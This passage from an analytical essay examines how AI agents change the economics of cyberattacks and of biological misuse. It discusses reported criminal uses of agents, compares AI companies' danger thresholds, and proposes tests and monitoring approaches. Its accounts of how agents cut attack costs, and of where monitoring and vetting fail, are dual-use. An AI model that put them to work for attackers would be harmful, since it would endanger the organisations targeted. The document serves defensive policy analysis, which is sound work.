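| Small | 100,000 | $500 | −$1,450 | $15 |

The hacker needs to gain more than $15,000 for an attack to be worthwhile, but someone using the agent needs only $200. The agent is half as likely to succeed, yet it makes 111,000 companies worth attacking instead of 1,000. If attackers tried all of them, break-ins would rise from 100 to 5,550, but total profit would less than double, from $3.5 million to about $6.4 million. Most of the new victims would have little to steal.

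Time is a separate limit. If $1,500 represents three days of a hacker's work, one hacker can attempt only about 80 companies a year and will choose the most promising. That leaves no time to attack hundreds of other large companies that would also be profitable targets.

The 2016 attack on Uber shows how tight this limit could be. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes how two criminals paid a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords against GitHub, a site where companies store their code. It found more than 100,000 that worked. The pair ranked the companies these would let them into by website popularity, and Uber came first. According to Sanabria, they had time to use only one other set of credentials before the police arrested them, leaving 99.997% unused.

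A lack of technical skill didn't stop the attackers, because they had hired someone for the hard part and already had the passwords. But the 99.997% of passwords they left unused can't all be counted as missed opportunities, since many may have led to nothing worth stealing and the arrests ended the work early. Still, an agent that could search all those code stores would have removed much of the protection ordinary companies got from the shortage of attackers.

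Anthropic's September report describes a theft on roughly that scale, in which AI agents did nearly all of the work. The attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They broke into a company that provides online software to other businesses, and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' systems. These tokens can let a thief into an account without a password.

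Anthropic argues that agents reduce the cost of an attack but leave the possible gain much the same, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". Shao (2026) draws the same conclusion about businesses that hackers would once have ignored, in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*.

The theft from the 200 customers supports this only in part. A software provider with that many business customers was always worth attacking, and the attackers had to break into it just once. The agents may have helped more afterwards, by working through the data and systems of so many organisations. Those customers became victims because adding each one to an attack already under way took little extra time or money.

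Running a model is now cheap enough that money hardly limits bulk attacks on weak targets, as the break-ins at about $50 each showed. Less skilled attackers do pay more, however. Sanabria calls even those break-ins inefficient, because the operators left everything to the agents and could have paid less by running models on their own machines.

Difficult targets still cost much more. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and Halstead and Righetti note that expert teams with very large computing budgets produced Mythos's best results. But an attacker with a stolen key pays nothing, and prices are falling. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for Fable in June and $8 for a better version in November.

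### Materials and physical work

AI agents don't reduce the money and time needed for biological attacks in the same way. An agent can attack a thousand websites at once, but it can't make cells grow faster, and a failed experiment uses up materials and often weeks of work. Unlike the novices in the Active Site trial, an attacker would also have to pay for a laboratory and obtain materials from suppliers who may ask questions.

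An agent can sometimes hire people to do what it cannot. However, someone paid to do laboratory work may wonder what it is for, so the attacker takes on the risks of any human accomplice. Sabotage that needs a person on site carries the same risks.

Attackers can cause some physical damage without anyone on site. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who had hacked an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Where a computer already controls the equipment, a physical attack faces much the same limits as any other hack.

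### Getting paid

Some researchers doubt that more break-ins lead to much more crime, because stealing something is only part of making money from it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argues that most internet users come to no harm each year, despite poor security, because an attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than those accounts were worth.

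In a later paper on stolen bank passwords, Florêncio and Herley argued that criminals had more passwords than they could use because they lacked "mules", people who pass stolen money through their own accounts so that the bank can't easily get it back. Researchers linked to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre added another limit in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), which describes how much of the trade depends on dull support work, such as keeping servers running and dealing with customers.

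Collecting the money can be added to the earlier formula as a cost, k, that the attacker pays only after a success:

Expected profit per target = p × (G − k) − c

The attack now pays only if G is larger than k + c ÷ p. The gain has to exceed k however cheap the attempt becomes. If negotiating and laundering cost $1,000 per victim, the 100,000 small companies in the table are not worth attacking even if the agent is free. The medium-sized companies are still worth attacking, at an expected profit of $190 each.

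Attackers may also earn less from each success. If thousands of newcomers offer the same kind of stolen data, its price drops, and the small companies in the table are no longer profitable to attack once a success brings in $200 or less. Extortion also takes time. An attacker who works 2,000 hours a year and spends ten hours on each paying victim can collect from at most 200 victims a year, no matter how many companies the agents get into.

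The Shadow Brokers had trouble selling the tools they had stolen. Before giving them away, they held an auction, hoping to raise $560 million. Halstead and Righetti report that the bids came to about $1,000, although a single exploit of the most powerful kind sells for about $10 million. Buyers didn't know exactly what they would get or whether the sellers would deliver, and losing bidders would not get their money back. Bidders also risked attracting the attention of the authorities. A newcomer with an AI agent would face much the same distrust.

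In the attacks described in Anthropic's recent report, people still made most of the decisions about how to profit from a theft, even where agents did almost everything else. One attacker took data from thousands of a software company's customers and also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws. Such rewards are easy to collect but far smaller than the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that another criminal in the report wanted for a single victim's data. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid that much.

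Agents weaken some of these limits. An agent can look up the names of a million people's dogs for very little money, so Florêncio and Herley's best-known example no longer holds. It can also do a lot of the boring work, including writing to victims and keeping servers running. Money mules are harder to replace, because a bank account needs a person's name on it. Still, the trade doesn't look close to saturated. Sanabria mentions one extortion group that reportedly made about $200 million in six months.

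Some schemes make money without negotiation or a buyer for stolen goods. Shao describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps. These personalities talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and users paid for messages with coins bought inside the apps. The studio still hired people to appear in live video calls.

Limits on what attackers can earn do less to limit the harm they cause. A company has to repair its systems whether or not the thief gets paid, and an inexperienced criminal may do the damage before discovering that nobody will pay. The Shadow Brokers' failure to sell their tools probably increased the harm, since the group then released them publicly.

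Attackers who don't want money don't have this problem. The political hacker who used stolen keys was a French speaker working alone. In the spring of 2026, the hacker targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The hacker combined the stolen records with earlier leaks in a search service on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

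## What threat models should condition on instead of skill

Every estimate of misuse conditions on something, meaning that it holds that thing fixed. A team that asks how much harm a science graduate could do with a model is conditioning on skill, while a team that asks how much harm anyone could do with it for $1,000 is conditioning on resources. The large AI companies face the same choice when they write thresholds, the descriptions of dangerous ability they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

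### Where the companies' thresholds mention skill

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each type of danger: "High" for a model that significantly worsens an existing risk, and "Critical" for one that could create a new kind of threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) list their own thresholds. The table paraphrases the main ones for weapons and hacking.

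| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Gives meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Helps the expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job through connected equipment |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale |
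| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a general goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Gives significant help in getting and using a weapon |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
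| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Not stated | Adds expected harm on a severe scale |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic mention the user's skill, and only for biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, OpenAI describes what the model can do and Google DeepMind describes the harm. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, although hacking accounts for much of the misuse the company has reported. Treating the two areas differently makes sense, because agents already carry out cyberattacks, while most of the evidence on biology is still about models giving advice.

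Anthropic's threshold for new weapons comes closest to dropping skill as a condition. It applies when a model can "functionally substitute" for expertise that only a few hundred people have. A footnote gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Anthropic therefore assumes a set budget and a fairly high level of ordinary skill, and asks whether the model can supply the rare expertise. Google DeepMind sorts attackers by resources alone but gives no amounts.

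None of the eight thresholds mentions intent. The companies consider it later, when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may argue, for example, that the people who get access to a model will not use it to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind considers how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and may accept weaker safeguards if they rarely have. What it calls "expected harm" also depends on intent, because it depends on how many people try to cause harm.

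Access gets a little more attention. OpenAI lists access to fissile material and specialised equipment among the barriers to nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed that model as Critical for hacking and described what it could do "with the right tools and access".

The wording of a threshold has practical effects. In August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, which it still defined as it had in 2025. It therefore paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework, mainly to bring together its safeguards for training and release.

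### A threshold without the novice

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "novice" users and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A version without the novice might read like this, with invented figures:

> Using the model in the form available to them, at least 1% of adults with $50,000 and six months to spend could create a known biological threat with only the materials and equipment that a private buyer can obtain.

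It no longer matters whether the model explains the work or does it. The original wording could also cover an agent, but it focuses evaluators on people with some technical background. If an agent does the work, someone with no technical background might do just as well.

The new form also accounts for price. In the Cairn campaign, running the models cost about $4 per site, and the agents got into roughly one site in twelve. $50 therefore pays for 12 attempts, which give a 65% chance of at least one break-in if the attempts are independent. Halving the price would allow 25 attempts and raise the chance to 89%, so a model could cross a threshold of "a 75% chance for $50" without getting any better. This calculation only holds for an attacker who will accept any victim, because repeated attempts on one company may all fail for the same reason. A threshold for hacking would have to specify which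 kind of attacker it covers.

A threshold that includes access applies to a release rather than a model. The same model might be below the threshold when a company runs it with strong safeguards, and above it once anyone can download the weights. OpenAI already works partly this way, since publishing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it can trigger a new assessment.

The main drawback of the new threshold is that it is harder to test. A 1% success rate among the 200 million people in Righetti's "everyone else" group would mean 2 million people succeeding, ten times as many as Righetti thinks could do the laboratory work without coaching. A lower threshold would be safer but would need a much larger trial. If none of n participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore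 take about 300 participants who all fail, roughly twice the 153 in the Active Site trial, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The new form also doesn't cover a model that helps only experts. Such a model might let a few hundred specialists do something much worse than before without ever bringing 1% of adults near success. Companies would have to keep separate thresholds for experts, like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic have now.

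Any single budget is also arbitrary, and a company could choose one that its model passes. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting success at several budgets, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million, following the OC scale. Varying the budget while holding headcount and expertise fixed would also separate attributes that the scale combines.

### Testing whether skill still matters

Evaluators can test whether skill still predicts success by giving people of different skill levels the same agent and the same tasks. They would measure each person's skill beforehand, without AI, and then plot success against it. For the low-skill end of the chart, they can give the agent a target and a goal and leave it alone, so they don't need to recruit novices.

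The table shows what such a test might find, with invented success rates.

| Who directs the agent | No agent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, after a minimal instruction | – | 10% | 55% |
| Novice | 1% | 15% | 55% |
| Trained person | 15% | 40% | 58% |
| Expert | 60% | 75% | 60% |

With agent B the curve is almost flat, so an operator's skill barely predicts whether the attack will work. Agent A makes the novice 15 times as likely to succeed and reduces the expert's advantage from 60-fold to fivefold, but the gap between them in percentage points hardly changes, from 59 to 60. Publishing the whole curve would be better than publishing one number for its slope, because that number depends so much on how evaluators calculate it.

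A flat line can also mean that the tasks were too hard or too easy. If nobody succeeds, neither skill nor the agent makes a difference. In the RAND study by Sperisen and colleagues, agents solved every challenge with no meaningful security advice from the researchers. An expert might have been faster but could not have solved more. The study therefore provides the low-skill end of the chart, and the line must be flat for those challenges, but the results can't show whether skill matters for harder ones. Testing that requires tasks that agents working alone sometimes fail.

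A minimal instruction doesn't always produce the worst performance. In the study of biology problems by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. People who know a little may misdirect an agent, so evaluators should also test some real novices.

Even a well-designed test needs many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of 50 runs with a minimal instruction and in 50% of 50 runs with an expert. The 95% confidence interval for the expert's advantage is about −9 to +29 percentage points, so expertise might make no difference or a large one. With 400 runs in each condition, the interval narrows to between 3 and 17 points, but 400 runs with experts would be far more expensive than 400 without a person. Evaluators should also decide in advance how small a difference they will treat as no difference, since a small study can easily miss a real effect.

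Companies already measure roughly what an expert could do with a model. OpenAI tries to estimate the most a capable attacker could get out of a model, so it tests with the strongest settings, the best supporting software and almost no refusals. Another run with a minimal instruction would show how much of that performance depends on the person using the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking practically requires such a run, because it covers a model that can plan and carry out an attack given only a general goal.

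The test should include the model with its safeguards on. If getting past them takes skill, then skill could make a large difference with the product people can buy, even if it makes none with the unprotected model.

### From ability to likelihood

A flat line shows that unskilled people could succeed but doesn't show whether they will try. *The PPOu Framework* (Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for judging how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular malicious purpose: plausibility (whether the system can do the task at all), performance (how well it does it), and observed use (whether people use it that way in practice).

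The stages help to sort the evidence. For hacking, a single successful demonstration is enough to establish plausibility, the RAND study and the slope test provide evidence about performance, and the OALABS logs and the accounts that Anthropic banned provide evidence of observed use. For biological weapons, the Active Site trial provides evidence about performance, though it used harmless stand-ins for the real task, and there is very little public evidence of observed use. Combining the three stages into a single score would hide this difference between hacking and biological weapons.

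An estimate based on observed use accounts for intent, because a person who uses an AI model for an attack evidently had the intent, the access and at least some of the ability. Modellers can also use the number of banned accounts to estimate the total number of malicious ones. Anthropic banned 832 accounts in the year that Guru and colleagues studied. If it caught 80% of the malicious accounts, there were about 1,040 in total, and if it caught 20%, there were about 4,160. These detection rates are hypothetical, and one person can have several accounts, but even two such different rates change the total only fourfold.

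The weakness of relying on observed use is that investigators can count attacks with a new type of agent only after they have happened. That may be tolerable for break-ins at online shops, but not for epidemics. An absence of cases also means little if the ability is new. Before 2025, hardly anyone had used an agent to rob a company, because agents were not good enough. The record of past attempts is therefore a weak reason to relax safeguards on a model that can do something its predecessors could not, although Google DeepMind's framework lets the company take that record into account.

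### What defenders can no longer assume

Organisations have threat models too, even if they never write them down. Irregular argues that most rest on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that few people can mount a sophisticated attack and that they will choose their targets carefully. Scarcity protects small companies that are unattractive targets, and it also helps large companies because they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts. Many security teams also expect most attackers to get stuck for lack of expertise, and rely on occasional reviews to catch the few who don't.

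Irregular expects the people who investigate alerts to be the first to struggle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team can investigate 200 alerts a day and receives 150. If attackers' agents raise that to 600, the team has to ignore two-thirds of them. Most real attacks could then go unexamined, even though the team's staff and software are as good as before. Agents can also help defenders sort alerts, so the outcome depends on which side adopts them faster. Irregular also recommends older measures that work regardless of who is attacking, such as designing systems so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach everything else.

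Murphy and Stone are most worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install fixes. Some of this is inertia, but some may have been a reasonable bet that attackers would not bother with them. That bet is no longer reasonable when attacks become cheaper.

Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to exploit new flaws sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders may not be enough. Suppose a flaw becomes public and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. If attackers need 21 days to write a working exploit, the company is exposed for nine days. If an agent writes it in one day, the company is exposed for 29. A company that installs the fix in 14 days would be safe in the first case but exposed for 13 days in the second.

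Defenders also lose a clue about who is attacking them. Investigators have often treated a polished attack as a sign of a skilled attacker, perhaps a state. That sign is weaker the more often unskilled people produce polished attacks. In the next table, which uses invented figures, one attacker in five is skilled.

| | Skilled attackers whose attacks look polished | Unskilled attackers whose attacks look polished | Chance that a polished attack came from a skilled attacker |
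|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 80% | 2% | 91% |
| With agents | 90% | 60% | 27% |

Before agents, 16 of every 100 attacks are polished and come from skilled attackers, and 1.6 are polished and come from unskilled ones, so a polished attack has a 91% chance of coming from a skilled attacker. With agents, the figures are 18 and 48, and the chance falls to 27%. Polish is then almost useless as evidence of skill, even though skilled attackers produce polished work more often than before. If agents also bring in more unskilled attackers, so that only one in ten is skilled, the chance falls to 14%.

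A company that mistakes a novice for a foreign intelligence service may spend money on the wrong defences, and a government that makes the same mistake could blame the wrong country. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because investigators who assume every good attack came from a novice with an agent could overlook a real spy. Better clues than skill might be things the agent does not choose, such as the type of victim, what the attacker did with the data and who paid for the servers. These point to intent and resources, though a careful attacker can fake some of them.

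### The trouble with estimating intent

The main objection to this approach is that researchers can measure skill but not intent. They can test 153 people in a laboratory, but no trial can show how many of them would commit mass murder. Intent can also change quickly after a war, an election or a round of redundancies. A company or government that looks for people with bad intentions may also end up treating whole groups as suspects.

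The objection is right about tasks where skill still predicts success. If the line in the slope test is steep, as it may well be for laboratory work, a threshold based on skill remains useful. Where the line is flat, even a precise measure of skill doesn't help, because skill doesn't predict success. The choice can therefore differ between hacking and biology, and can change as models improve.

The rewritten threshold also doesn't require anyone to estimate intent. Money, time and access are observable, and researchers can fix them in a trial much as they fix skill. Threat models need to estimate intent only to predict what people will do, rather than what they could do. Models based on skill need it for that too, and Righetti's assumption that biologists are more likely to try is already a kind of profile.

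Modellers can deal with some of the uncertainty by using ranges. Righetti's baseline rates run from 0.01 to 0.3 attempts per million capable people a year. If a million people are capable, that means between one attempt a century and about one every three years, a difference that could easily change a decision. If 100 million are capable, the range is from one attempt a year to 30. A government would probably want strong protection at either end of that range, so a better estimate of intent matters most when the number of capable people is small or moderate.

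But a range can give false confidence if its ends are also guesses. People who become capable only because of an agent may be much more or much less inclined to attack than anyone in Righetti's groups. If the range is wide enough, people can also justify almost any policy by quoting the end they prefer.

AI companies can replace some of the guesswork by monitoring what people do with their accounts rather than judging them by who they are. But very few users are dangerous. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 plan an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous, so someone has to examine each case before the company punishes anyone.

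Security researchers' work would trigger many of the false alarms because it looks like an attack. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Monitoring also has to be fast. In its own research systems, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, and it estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The agents in the RAND study finished each challenge in under an hour, so an alert after 30 minutes might stop a similar attack partway through, but an alert that nobody read for a day would come too late.

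Restricting access is the response that depends least on knowing users' intent. A company that gives its most dangerous tools only to 500 vetted security teams doesn't need to know how many of its other customers would misuse them. It still has to judge the 500 teams, but that is much easier than judging everyone. Vetting can be unfair, since a large bank can prove that it has a security team more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software in a country the company knows little about. A vetted team can also include someone with a grudge, and neither vetting nor monitoring covers people who run a similar open model themselves.

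Because intent can change quickly, a company should accept less uncertainty about it when making decisions it can't reverse. If the company runs a model on its own servers, it can rely on a current estimate of how many people want to misuse the model, and tighten access if the estimate rises. But it can't take back published weights, so before publishing them it should consider the highest attempt rate that seems plausible over the whole time people are likely to use the model, even if hardly anyone wants to misuse it today.
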